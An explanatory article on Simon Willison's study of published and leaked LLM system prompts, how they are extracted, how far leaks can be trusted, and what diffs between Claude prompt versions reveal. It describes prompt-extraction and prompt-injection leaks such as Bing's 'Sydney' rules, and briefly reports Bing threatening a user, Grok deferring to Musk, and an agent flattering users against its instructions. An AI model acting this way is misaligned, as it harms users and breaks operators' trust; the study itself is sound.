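# Simon Willison's analysis of published and leaked LLM system prompts

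## What is a system prompt, and how does Willison get hold of them?

A system prompt is text that a company or developer gives a large language model before the user's first message to tell it how to behave. In apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, it includes the model's name, the date, rules about tone and what to refuse, and instructions for tools such as web search. The prompt can be thousands of words long in the big chat apps, and few companies show it to their users.

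Simon Willison, an independent programmer, has collected and annotated system prompts on his blog since February 2023. According to his *About me* page, he co-created Django, a framework for building websites, has blogged since 2002, and wrote LLM, a command-line program for running language models. He also coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that insert the attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. Several of the early leaks came from such attacks. AI companies often give him early access to products and free credits. He says he has taken no payment from them except a fee from OpenAI for his time at a filmed GPT-5 preview.

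By late November 2026, Willison had filed 57 posts under the tag "system-prompts". One describes a short prompt for sorting political fundraising emails that Derek Willis wrote and published himself, so the tag isn't limited to secret prompts.

### The parts of a prompt

When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, added system prompts for developers in November 2023, Willison noted that the system prompt was the text before the marker that opens the user's first turn. Anthropic promised that the model would follow this text more closely than anything after it. OpenAI's interface takes the instructions and the conversation in separate fields, but according to Willison it then joins them into one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Because the model receives its instructions as part of the same text as the conversation, it can repeat them to a user.

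Carrigan (2024) reproduces a thread in which Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, gives two reasons for using system prompts. They supply "live" information such as the date, which a model cannot learn in training, and they let the company adjust the model's behaviour between rounds of training. For example, Claude had been acting as though it could open web links, so in mid-March 2024 Anthropic added a line saying that it could not and should ask the user to paste in the text instead.

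A system prompt includes core instructions (identity, tone, refusals, knowledge cutoff) and tool descriptions, which can be much longer. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares five Claude prompts published by Anthropic with leaked versions of the same prompts. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked versions 20,215, and most of the extra text covered tools and how to call them.

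In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found evidence of the same division. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. Its answer described further blocks that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on, covering memory, web search and citations, file creation, and the rules for ending a conversation. A model's description of its own input is weaker evidence than a copy of the text, but this one fits the lengths that Patsakis and colleagues measured.

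The chat app's system prompt is absent when developers reach a model through the API, the interface for calling it from their own programs. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, changes to the prompts for its website and mobile apps do not apply to the API. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API. In August 2024 the app's prompt instructed Claude to respond as if it were completely face blind, and Willison (2024) wondered whether the model might do better with faces when a developer called it without that instruction.

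The API can also include hidden text. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without supplying one, and got the right answer. He then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the same date in French. He concluded that OpenAI was probably adding another prompt, which a developer's own instructions did not replace.

### From Bing to Anthropic's release notes

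Willison's first example came from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. On February 9, 2023, Willison (2023) quoted some of the chatbot's rules, which Kevin Liu had extracted. The rules included its internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Six days later, Willison (2023), in *Bing*, wrote a long post about the chatbot's bizarre behavior. It had argued with a user about what year it was and told another, Marvin von Hagen, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Willison also reprinted the full "Sydney document" that von Hagen had obtained.

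Willison also tried to explain the product's behaviour by its instructions, which was already a habit of his. He suggested tentatively that Microsoft might have skipped the training with human feedback that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, and tried to get the behaviour it wanted by describing it in a prompt. He also thought the weirdness may have come from a single line asking for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". The document was weak evidence for either idea, since a list of rules does not show how a model was trained.

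Over the next year, Willison used prompts mostly to find out how new features worked. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let ChatGPT users describe themselves once instead of in every conversation. The writer and developer known as swyx extracted the relevant part of the system prompt. It contained the user's profile, a warning that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and an instruction to consider quietly whether it applied.

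ChatGPT gained a memory feature in February 2024, and this time Willison extracted the system prompt himself. OpenAI had added a tool called "bio" to it. According to the tool's description, anything the model wrote to "bio" would appear in the model's context in future conversations. Willison called the design delightfully simple.

Companies had mostly kept quiet about their system prompts, leaving outsiders to publish them, but in March 2024 Askell posted the Claude 3 system prompt and explained it in detail. Willison (2024) was pleased to see a provider "proudly documenting" its prompt rather than treating it as a hidden implementation detail.

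Anthropic began officially publishing its default system prompts on August 26, 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* quotes the post in which Anthropic's Alex Albert announced a new section of the company's documentation that would log changes to the prompts. The first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each dated July 12, 2024. From then on, Willison had a dated official text for at least one company's chat models. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes the browsable history he later made from the series.

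### Where the text comes from

Company pages are his most reliable source, though they include only what a company chooses to publish. Open-source code is nearly as reliable, and it is often available for coding agents, which are programs in which a model reads, writes and runs code on the user's behalf. When Google released its agent Gemini CLI in June 2025, the core prompt was in a public source file, and Willison copied it out the same day. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Mistral's Vibe are also open source.

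Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closed, and Willison wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had chosen not to publish the agent's prompts. But the program sends its requests from the user's own computer, where they can be logged. Willison read the tool definitions using claude-trace, a tool by Mario Zechner that logs this traffic. Such a log is good evidence because it records what the program actually sent. This method does not help with an ordinary chat app, because the company can assemble the prompt on its own servers. Installed software sometimes also contains prompt text in its files, as in the Windsurf case below.

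For the rest, he depends on extraction, in which someone gets a model to repeat the text that precedes the conversation. He sometimes does this himself, as with ChatGPT's scheduled tasks in January 2025, and sometimes relies on others, such as the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who obtained the prompt for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, that same month. He also mixes sources freely. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) annotates Anthropic's published text alongside leaked tool descriptions that Anthropic had left out.

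### How far a leaked prompt can be trusted

In a November 2024 note on ChatGPT's new search feature, Willison (2024) was confident that the system prompt passage he had extracted was real, even though language models can make up plausible instructions. In his experience, models "don't hallucinate their system prompts", because they are very good at repeating text from earlier in the same conversation.

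Willison's reasoning is sound, since copying text already in its context is much easier for a model than recalling a fact from training. But he was reporting his experience, not the result of a test. Even an accurate copy may explain little about how a system behaves. In the same note, the extracted text indicated that ChatGPT could look up local information, but Willison wrote that he never worked out how it had also returned his IP address.

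Willison had been more careful with Bing. He wrote that the Sydney document looked as though it could be an invention, except that several people had produced effectively the same thing by different approaches. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge that the leaks contained the rules and the codename.

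A commenter on *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued, however, that the leaks were incomplete and not wholly real. A Microsoft product manager had said that they left out major parts of the prompt, namely its worked examples, and the commenter thought the bot was probably inventing some commands. The commenter concluded that nothing could be inferred from the leaks, which seems too strong given Microsoft's confirmation. The point about omissions still holds, because people who all get the same text may all have missed the same part, even if the model probably did not invent what they got.

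A faithfully copied system prompt may still contain false information. In April 2024 an unexplained model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Its apparent system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI and based on the GPT-4 architecture, with a knowledge cutoff of November 2023. Willison published the prompt with a warning that system prompts only influence behaviour and "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". He guessed that the model was a preview of some kind of "GPT 4.5". A week later, an error message that exposed details of the underlying API platform confirmed that the model was OpenAI's, as the prompt had indicated.

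A month before this warning, Willison had written about a real example in the prompt for DBRX, an openly licensed model from Databricks. One line told the model that it had not been trained on copyrighted books, song lyrics or news articles. Just above that line in the source code, a developer had left a comment conceding that what followed was "likely not entirely accurate", which a leaked copy of the prompt would not have included. The line was there because it led the model to give better answers about itself.

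Another problem is that a prompt found inside a product may not be one the product uses. In February 2025 Willison heard that Windsurf, a code editor from the company Codeium, had a quirky prompt, and he found one by searching the installed application. It cast the model as an expert coder who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor had been killed for failing to check its work, and who would receive a billion dollars for doing the job well. Willison was surprised that a recent model would need such a prompt and wondered whether Codeium had test results to justify it. Andy Zhang, an engineer at Windsurf, replied that the text was "purely for r&d" and not used in production. Willison reported nothing to the contrary. If Zhang was right, the prompt was authentic, but no customer's model ever received it.

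A model that can search the web might return a prompt it found online instead of its own, a possibility the November 2024 argument does not cover. In July 2025 users were trying to get the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's chatbot, and one of them obtained a plausible text. Willison added a note that Heavy might have run a search and returned the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, and that it was impossible to tell from outside.

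Willison looks for a second line of evidence when he can. He accepted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, after several approaches gave him the same result. The hidden GPT-5 prompt was harder to confirm because the model resisted extraction. Only Tommy Hughes had managed it, and Willison could not reproduce his result. He searched GitHub for "oververbosity", an odd word in Hughes's text, and found it in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. He then asked GPT-5 what its oververbosity setting was. The reply was about 3 out of 10, which matched the leaked text, though his question had mentioned no number. He wrote only that he suspected the leak was accurate.

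Patsakis and colleagues measured how much some leaked prompts overlap with the official texts. They assembled 407 prompts from four public collections, covering 62 vendors. Only 31 were official texts, all from Anthropic, and the researchers could not verify that the others were accurate, complete or correctly dated. For the five Claude models with both an official and a leaked version, they calculated the share of five-word sequences in the official text that appeared word for word in the leaked file. The share was between 76% and 94% for four of the pairs and 38% for the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they flagged as an outlier.

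This mostly supports Willison, because the four leaked files contain most of the genuine text. But the check covers only the part that Anthropic publishes. The other 17,000 or so words in an average leaked file are the tool material that interests him most, and there is no official version to compare them with.

Successive leaks are an even less reliable record of how prompts change. In the official series for Claude's Sonnet models, Anthropic added and removed an average of 1,319 words from one release to the next. In a leaked series for Claude, the average was 15,049. Some of that change may be real, because the leaked files are several times longer and include tool text that changes with the product. But Patsakis and colleagues treat it as a sign that the leaks are unstable, and they warn against reading such a series as a history of what ran in production. Most of the files also can't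 be checked by comparing independent copies, which is what persuaded Willison about Bing, because 341 of the 407 have no duplicate in another of the four collections.

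## What do system prompts tell users that the manuals do not?

Willison reads system prompts mainly as documentation. To make a feature work, a company has to tell the model what the feature does and when to use it, and that text is often more detailed than anything the company writes for its customers. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, his blog's archive page on the subject, gives an example from the summer of 2025. Anthropic released two major features for the Claude apps within a couple of days and documented them only in short announcements on Twitter, so he had to reverse engineer them to find out what they did.

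Users could ask the model instead, but in October 2025 Willison called it "infuriating how bad LLM tools are at answering questions about themselves". He was not surprised, since a model's training data is older than the latest version of the product it runs in. He liked the solution in Claude Code, whose system prompt links to an index of the program's online documentation and instructs the model to look there when a user asks what Claude Code can do. He wished ChatGPT and the Claude app did the same. Where the documentation is thin and the model can't look anything up, the system prompt is what he calls the "missing manual".

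In May 2025, while annotating the system prompt for Claude 4, Willison also suggested that a rule in a prompt often means the model used to do what the rule forbids, just as an odd warning sign usually means somebody once did something very stupid. Companies have confirmed this for some rules, such as Anthropic's line about web links. In July 2025, xAI disclosed that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it had been searching for what Elon Musk or xAI had said on the topic. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

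But companies also add rules for other reasons. In August 2026 the prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a notice about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to two other Claude models in June. Those events came after the model's training data ended, so the notice gave it new information and isn't evidence of past misbehaviour. Unless the company explains why it added a rule, reading that rule as a sign of past misbehaviour is a guess.

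### The published part of the Claude 4 prompt

Willison's annotation starts with the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In several rules, Anthropic told Claude to write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullet points, and to avoid lists in casual chat. Willison took the repetition as a sign that language models have a strong tendency to answer with lists. Claude could still use a list if the user explicitly asked for one, so users who want bullet points have to ask for them.

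Anthropic also told Claude not to explain why it was refusing a request, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying", a wording that made Willison laugh out loud. The rule means that a curt refusal is deliberate, and that the user may not learn from it which part of the request caused the problem. Anthropic also told Claude to assume a legal and legitimate purpose when a message was ambiguous, so it may be worth rewording a request that Claude has misread. For weapons of mass destruction and malicious code, Claude had to refuse even if the person seemed to have a good reason, so arguing probably won't help.

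The last paragraph of rules barred Claude from opening a reply by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or "any other positive adjective". Willison connected this rule to sycophancy in language models and to ChatGPT's trouble with it a few weeks earlier. Users of the app can infer that a lack of opening praise is not a judgment of their idea.

None of this applies through the API. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 there which model it was, it said only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, whereas the app's prompt includes the exact model name.

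Willison also used the prompt to explain how a common annoyance, irrelevant remarks in a model's replies, may come from the system prompt. Anthropic's prompt gave the result of the 2024 US presidential election and instructed the model not to mention it unless it was relevant. According to Willison, models tend to talk about what is in their system prompts because that text is often much longer than the user's opening question.

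### The leaked tool descriptions

Willison found the most useful material in the leaked tool descriptions. In the five pairs of Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared, tools and protocols averaged 17% of the words in the published versions and 57% in the leaked ones. Safety policy's share fell from 34.5% to 9%. These percentages are rough, but the gap is large. The researchers sorted the paragraphs with a simple keyword program, which agreed with the reference label for only 35 of 48 test passages.

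The instructions for Claude's search tool alone came to 6,471 tokens. Anthropic told Claude to answer from its own knowledge when the information was stable and to search when a topic was changing quickly or the user explicitly needed current information. In unclear cases, Claude was to answer first and then offer to search. A user who wants a stable fact checked online should therefore ask for a search.

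Willison summarised the next part as saying that Claude could run up to five searches, but this is a misreading. The leaked text has a scale from no tool calls to "over 5" for complex queries, and a tool call can also be something other than a search, such as opening a page or looking in the user's files. For research questions the scale runs from 2 to 20 calls:

- 2 to 4 for simple comparisons
- 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources
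- 10 or more for reports and detailed strategies

Willison pointed out that including "deep dive", "comprehensive", "evaluate" or "make a report" in a complex request raises the minimum number of tool calls to five. Users can add one of these phrases when they want a thorough answer and leave it out when they want a quick one. Anthropic also listed words such as "our" and "my" as signs that a question needs a company's internal tools as well as the web, so an employee who wants Claude to look in company files can ask about "our sales".

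The copyright rules limited Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words per response and banned song lyrics altogether. Anthropic repeated the rules often, and Willison counted three statements that Claude is not a lawyer. Users who need the exact wording of a source have to open it themselves.

The instructions for artifacts, the small apps that Claude builds in the chat, read most like a conventional manual. Anthropic listed the code libraries that an artifact could load, including D3, Plotly and Chart.js for charts, Three.js for 3D graphics, Papa Parse for CSV files and SheetJS for Excel files. Users can check this list to see whether their idea is likely to work before they ask for it. For landing pages and marketing sites, Anthropic told Claude to aim for a "wow factor" and to treat static designs as the exception, so a user who wants a plain page should ask for one.

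Another rule banned localStorage and sessionStorage, two features that web pages use to keep data in the browser, because using them would make the artifact fail. The app had to hold everything in memory instead, so a to-do list would lose its entries when the user closed it. Willison gave such limits as one reason he copies the code out of Claude and hosts it on his own site, which other users can also do.

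### Other products

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, called the leaked prompt for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, better written documentation than any of the official sources. In it, OpenAI told Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as making a purchase or sending a message, but not before adding items to a cart. A user could therefore let Operator fill the cart and expect it to ask before paying.

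Willison described the prompt for Google's Gemini CLI as "extremely accurate and concise documentation". It listed the technologies the agent should prefer when the user had not chosen any, such as React with Bootstrap for a website's front end, so programmers who wanted something else had to name it.

ChatGPT's study mode, released in July 2025, was little more than a prompt, since OpenAI said that custom system instructions powered it. Under these instructions, ChatGPT was to ask for the student's level and, if it got no answer, explain things at a tenth-grade level. University students can avoid this default by stating their level at the start.

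GitHub Spark, which appeared the same month, builds web apps from written descriptions. Willison (2025), in *Using GitHub Spark to reverse engineer GitHub Spark*, had Spark turn its own prompt of almost 5,000 words into a documentation site. He learned from the site how Spark apps store data and call language models. He also had Spark inspect the server it was running on, but he could not confirm the results because Spark did not show the commands it ran.

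Willison still needed this approach in August 2026. He described ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI had announced in July, as "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product". According to mathspp's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026), he used it to build a website listing ChatGPT Work's tools and skills so he could figure out what it offered.

### Errors and gaps in the manual

The Claude 4 prompt contained at least one error. Anthropic listed the libraries available for artifacts, then stated in capitals that no others were installed or could be imported. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run artifacts that used Pyodide, a version of Python for web browsers, and had seen it on the list of code that Claude's security settings allowed. A user who trusted the prompt would have given up on Python unnecessarily. Still, Claude worked from this text when it wrote artifacts, so the text was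 good evidence of which libraries Claude would choose if the user didn't name one.

The knowledge cutoff was a less clear case. Anthropic's model comparison table gave both Claude 4 models a training data cutoff of March 2025, but the prompt put their "reliable knowledge cutoff" at the end of January. Willison suggested that Anthropic might have chosen the earlier date to stop Claude from answering confidently about February and March, for which its information might be incomplete. If so, both dates could be right, since training data can include some material from a month without covering it well. Users therefore have reason to treat Claude's knowledge of those two months as patchy, but they would have to read both documents to find that out.

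A long prompt can also omit basic facts. The thousands of tokens about search did not include the search engine's name, and Willison could only say he believed it was still Brave.

Prompts also go out of date quickly. In June 2025 Willison used leaked tool descriptions to explain how artifacts could send their own prompts to Claude. By July 31 Anthropic had changed the mechanism, and he added a link to new instructions.

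### How closely models follow their prompts

A bigger problem for the documentation argument is that a model may not follow its prompt. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 an instruction, taken from an older Claude prompt, to check classic puzzles for altered details, and it still got an altered riddle wrong.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's prompts with its conversations. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. The transcripts came from two studies with 185 participants and contained 17,930 turns, counting both the agent's and the participants'. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns by hand. The researchers then tested language models against this sample and used the best ones to label all the turns.

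The second study's prompt told the agent to keep replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies complied. It also told the agent not to be "overly agreeable" or to validate everything automatically, yet the agent praised or reassured participants in 51.7% of its turns. Excluding brief openers such as "Great", the figure was about a third. The prompt also asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns. The rate was 1.1% in the first study, whose prompt had not asked for challenges.

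Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that anyone could check from its output, and ignored rules about manner. Their figures don't entirely fit that conclusion. The first prompt limited the agent to one question at a time, which is easy to check, but the agent still asked for several answers in 39% of its turns. Praise fell from 84% of turns in the first study to 52% in the second, after the researchers made the instruction about praise firmer, though the participants were also different.

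One reason to trust some lines of a system prompt more than others is that users can easily check whether the model follows them. For Anthropic's rule on flattery, they can look at whether a reply opens with a compliment. But Claude could follow that rule and still praise a bad idea in the second sentence.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five newer models write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include, words to avoid and an exact closing sentence. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of its responses with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. These figures combine trials with the rules in the system prompt and trials with the rules in the user's message.

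The fall to zero overstates the problem, because one mistake makes the whole response count as a failure. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 80 in less than 2% of its responses. Also, every rule in Eliav's test applied to every essay, whereas most rules in a product's prompt matter only occasionally. The ban on song lyrics does not compete with other rules in the same way when the conversation is about spreadsheets. Users still should not expect a model to follow every relevant line of a long prompt every time.

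Strong models do better on some other tests. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicts between instructions of different rank, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.2 overall and GPT-5 Mini, on its low setting, scored 86.4. These tests do not show how much differences between real product prompts change the products' behavior, and Patsakis and colleagues also leave that question open.

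### The constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents about how they want their models to behave in general. Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It uses the constitution in training, so the document influences Claude even when there is no system prompt. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times.

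These documents explain more of the reasons behind the rules than the prompts do. Both companies object to sycophancy in them, and Anthropic's constitution explains that Claude should serve people's long-term interests and not just please them. On sycophancy, the Claude 4 prompt had only a rule about how a reply may begin. Under the constitution, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The only reason the Claude 4 prompt gave for how to handle refusals was that explanations sound preachy.

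In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to answer harmless questions about its preferences as if they were hypothetical. Willison needed an earlier Anthropic essay, *Claude's Character*, to make sense of this rule. He used to find the idea of a model with preferences horrifying, but the essay had changed his mind. In it, Anthropic argued that models pick up opinions and biases in training, and that a model trained to deny them would seem more objective than it is.

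The Model Spec also ranks conflicting instructions, placing OpenAI's rules above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. Willison used this ranking to explain why GPT-5 could still give the date after he had added his own system prompt. OpenAI's hidden instructions presumably took precedence over his.

Neither document helps much with particular features. Users who want to know which chart libraries an artifact can load, or how to get Claude to consult more sources, still need the tool descriptions, which Willison asked Anthropic to publish.

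## What can be learned by comparing versions of a prompt?

A system prompt shows what a company tells its model on a particular date. A diff between two versions also shows what the company changed. In 2026, Willison built a way to compare versions of all the Claude prompts that Anthropic has published.

### The Git history

When Willison started in April, Anthropic kept its published prompts on one long page, which it also offered as Markdown, a plain-text format. He had Claude Code split the text into a file for each model and each model family and save the files in Git, a program that programmers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code back-dated each saved version, or commit, to the day Anthropic had published the prompt. Git's ordinary commands then work on the prompts, including one that shows which version introduced each line.

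By September Anthropic had given each model its own page, and Willison had Claude Fable 5.1 build a better collection. The file for a model family, such as Opus, contains the prompt for its latest release, and the file's history contains the prompts for earlier releases. Other files track a single model's prompt, because Anthropic sometimes edits a prompt without releasing a new model, as it did twice with Opus 4.

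The system runs once a day. Because Willison finds reading diffs a little tiresome, it also sends each change to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which summarises it in bullet points. He chose Luna partly because it was cheap, but mainly because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts, which might affect its opinions. Claude still has some influence over the summaries, because Fable 5.1 wrote Luna's instructions, including what counts as interesting and what to skip. Readers who doubt a summary can check the diff.

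### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used the April version of the history to compare the prompts of two models released ten weeks apart. In a new section, Anthropic told Claude to make a reasonable attempt when a request left out minor details, instead of interviewing the user first. Claude was to ask beforehand only if it couldn't answer without the missing information. If a tool could supply that information, for instance by checking a calendar, Claude was to use the tool before asking the user to look it up.

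Anthropic also told Claude to run the tool_search tool before saying that it had no access to something, such as the user's location or files. Willison inferred that the chat app could now keep some tools in reserve and look them up when needed. The inference is fairly safe because the instruction would make little sense without such a feature.

Other changes concerned safety and tone. Once Claude had refused a request for reasons of child safety, it had to treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution. If a user showed signs of disordered eating, it could not give specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise. Claude also had to keep its replies and caveats short, and it could decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue. Willison connected this last change to the popular trick of forcing a chatbot to answer yes or no to a controversial question and taking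 a screenshot.

Willison could not compare the tool descriptions in the same way because Anthropic doesn't publish them, so he asked Claude to list its tools. It gave 23 names, including tools for recipes, weather and sports data. He wrote that he didn't believe the list had changed since Opus 4.6, but he had no official earlier list to check it against.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, part of a newer model family that it ranks above Opus. Willison thought the most interesting change in its system prompt was a long section on copyright. Anthropic barred Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even a chorus or lines that the user pastes in one at a time. Once Claude refuses a request, it must also refuse narrower versions of it. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely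 on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word.

A similar rule covers pictures that Claude draws with code. Claude may not draw logos, album covers or known characters, even if it changes a character's pose or colours. Anthropic included an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the same request and got almost the same reply, including the offer of an axolotl. This is good evidence that the example affects Claude's output, at least for a request that matches it exactly.

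He also described as new a paragraph in which Anthropic told Claude to refuse advice on dosing and producing illegal drugs but to give life-saving information, such as overdose signs and dangerous interactions. Most of this was already policy. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian-language page for the June prompt, has a shorter rule that also prohibits dosing advice and allows life-saving information. The more important addition was a referral to three outside drug-safety sites: DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki. According to Willison, no earlier Claude prompt had linked to a site other than Anthropic's own, which he confirmed by running a script on all the other prompts on record. Anyone with the same files can repeat this check without guessing at Anthropic's motives.

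Drew Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the same two models using leaked text, which includes the search instructions. The Fable 5 version recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as needed to answer well, "and no more". Breunig suggested that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally, or that Anthropic had trained it specifically for this task. Either way, Willison's 2025 advice about phrases that raise the number of tool calls may be out of date. However, Patsakis and colleagues warned that differences between leaks are weaker evidence than differences between official texts.

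### When a new rule is not new

Anthropic had already published elsewhere several of the lines that Willison presented as additions in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French-language page for a prompt dated July 24, contains three of them word for word: the request for brief replies, the ban on saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward", and the statement that Claude deserves respectful engagement and needn't apologise to rude users. Part of that statement is older, since Willison (2025) quoted a similar line from the Opus 4.5 prompt in November 2025.

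His diff was accurate, because these lines were missing from the Fable 5 prompt. But it compared Fable only with Fable. Putting the prompts in date order shows a different history for two of the rules:

| Model | Date in 2026 | General rule on brief replies | Ban on "honestly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | Yes | No |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | No | No |
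| Opus 5 | July 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who wants to know when Anthropic introduced a rule therefore has to look across the families.

The Opus 5 prompt also casts doubt on one of Breunig's explanations. He complained that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists without the bullets, and he partly blamed a system prompt that discouraged bullets. Fable 5's prompt did have such a rule, but the published Opus 5 prompt allowed lists whenever they helped with clarity. If both models write this way, the rule in Fable 5's prompt can't be the main reason.

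Another change suggests that a deletion may reveal little about a company's motives. Anthropic had told Fable 5 not to encourage users to rely on it, thank them merely for reaching out, or ask them to keep talking. These rules are missing from the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Breunig wrote that at best they had made conversations end too abruptly, and at worst they had reduced how much people used Claude. He said he would love to see the data, since the diff would look the same in either case.

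### Does dropping a rule mean that the model has improved?

If companies add rules to correct bad behaviour, they might remove them once the behaviour is fixed. Willison tested this idea in May 2025 by comparing Anthropic's prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic had told the model to number each letter when counting letters in a word, and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case someone had altered the puzzle. Both rules were gone from the Claude 4 prompt, and Willison wondered whether the new models could do these tasks without them.

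Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", a question that earlier models often got wrong. It answered correctly both in the app and through the API. He then tried Riley Goodside's version of a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "He's my son!" In the classic riddle, the surgeon is the boy's mother. In Goodside's version, the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve, but Sonnet 4 answered both in the app and through the API that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the old puzzle rule didn't help.

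So Anthropic may have removed the rule on counting because the model had improved, but that can't be why it removed the rule on puzzles, at least for this riddle. It may have removed that rule because it didn't work. Willison tried only one question of each type, though, and "strawberry" is such a famous example that a correct answer is weak evidence of counting ability in general.

Breunig explained such rules more confidently. He called them hotfixes, a programmer's term for quick repairs made before a proper one is ready. Anthropic, he said, notices a problem too late to train it away, adds a line to the prompt, and removes the line when the next model has been trained to avoid the problem. His new example was Claude 4's ban on opening with praise, which he attributed to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy about a month earlier. He thought the Claude 4 prompt confirmed his theory, because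 all the hotfixes he had identified in Claude 3.7's prompt were gone and the model could now count the Rs in "strawberry". Willison's riddle is a counterexample to Breunig's general claim.

Changes to the ban on the word "honestly" are harder to explain. Anthropic dropped the ban from the Opus 4.7 prompt, "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way", Willison wrote, but restored it three months later with Opus 5. In a revised version of the Fable 5.1 post, Breunig traced nine rules through Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, including rules on emojis, lists and mentions of the knowledge cutoff. He concluded that Anthropic trains its models out of many of the habits these rules address, but that some come back, including the overuse of "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually".

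That could be right, in which case Willison's guess about Opus 4.7 was right too. But Opus 4.7 may have kept saying "honestly" while Anthropic put up with it for a few months, in which case the model never improved. To find out, someone would have to count how often each model uses the word when called through the API. Neither Willison nor Breunig reported such a count.

Some deletions are easier to explain than others. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude that Donald Trump was the current president. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this because its training data contained so many corrections of Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Opus 4.7 had a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026, a year after the inauguration, and Anthropic dropped the line. The cutoff date supports Willison's explanation with evidence from outside the comparison of the two prompts.

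### Did a lawsuit cause the ban on song lyrics?

Willison doubted it was a coincidence that Anthropic added the lyrics section within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. The published prompts for Fable 5 and Opus 5 had no rule on lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* reported that the publishers filed their complaint on August 28, 2026, and Anthropic's *Release notes* put the launch of Fable 5.1 on September 1, four days later. That was enough time, since a company can add a paragraph to a prompt in an afternoon.

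But the ban on lyrics is older than the lawsuit. The leaked search instructions for Claude 4 already prohibited lyrics in May 2025, and gave the example of a parent asking for a verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party. Willison had written about that ban, though he didn't mention it when he suggested the connection with the lawsuit. The published Fable 5 prompt has no lyrics rule, but Anthropic may not have dropped the ban. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, the company publishes only a short core of the full text.

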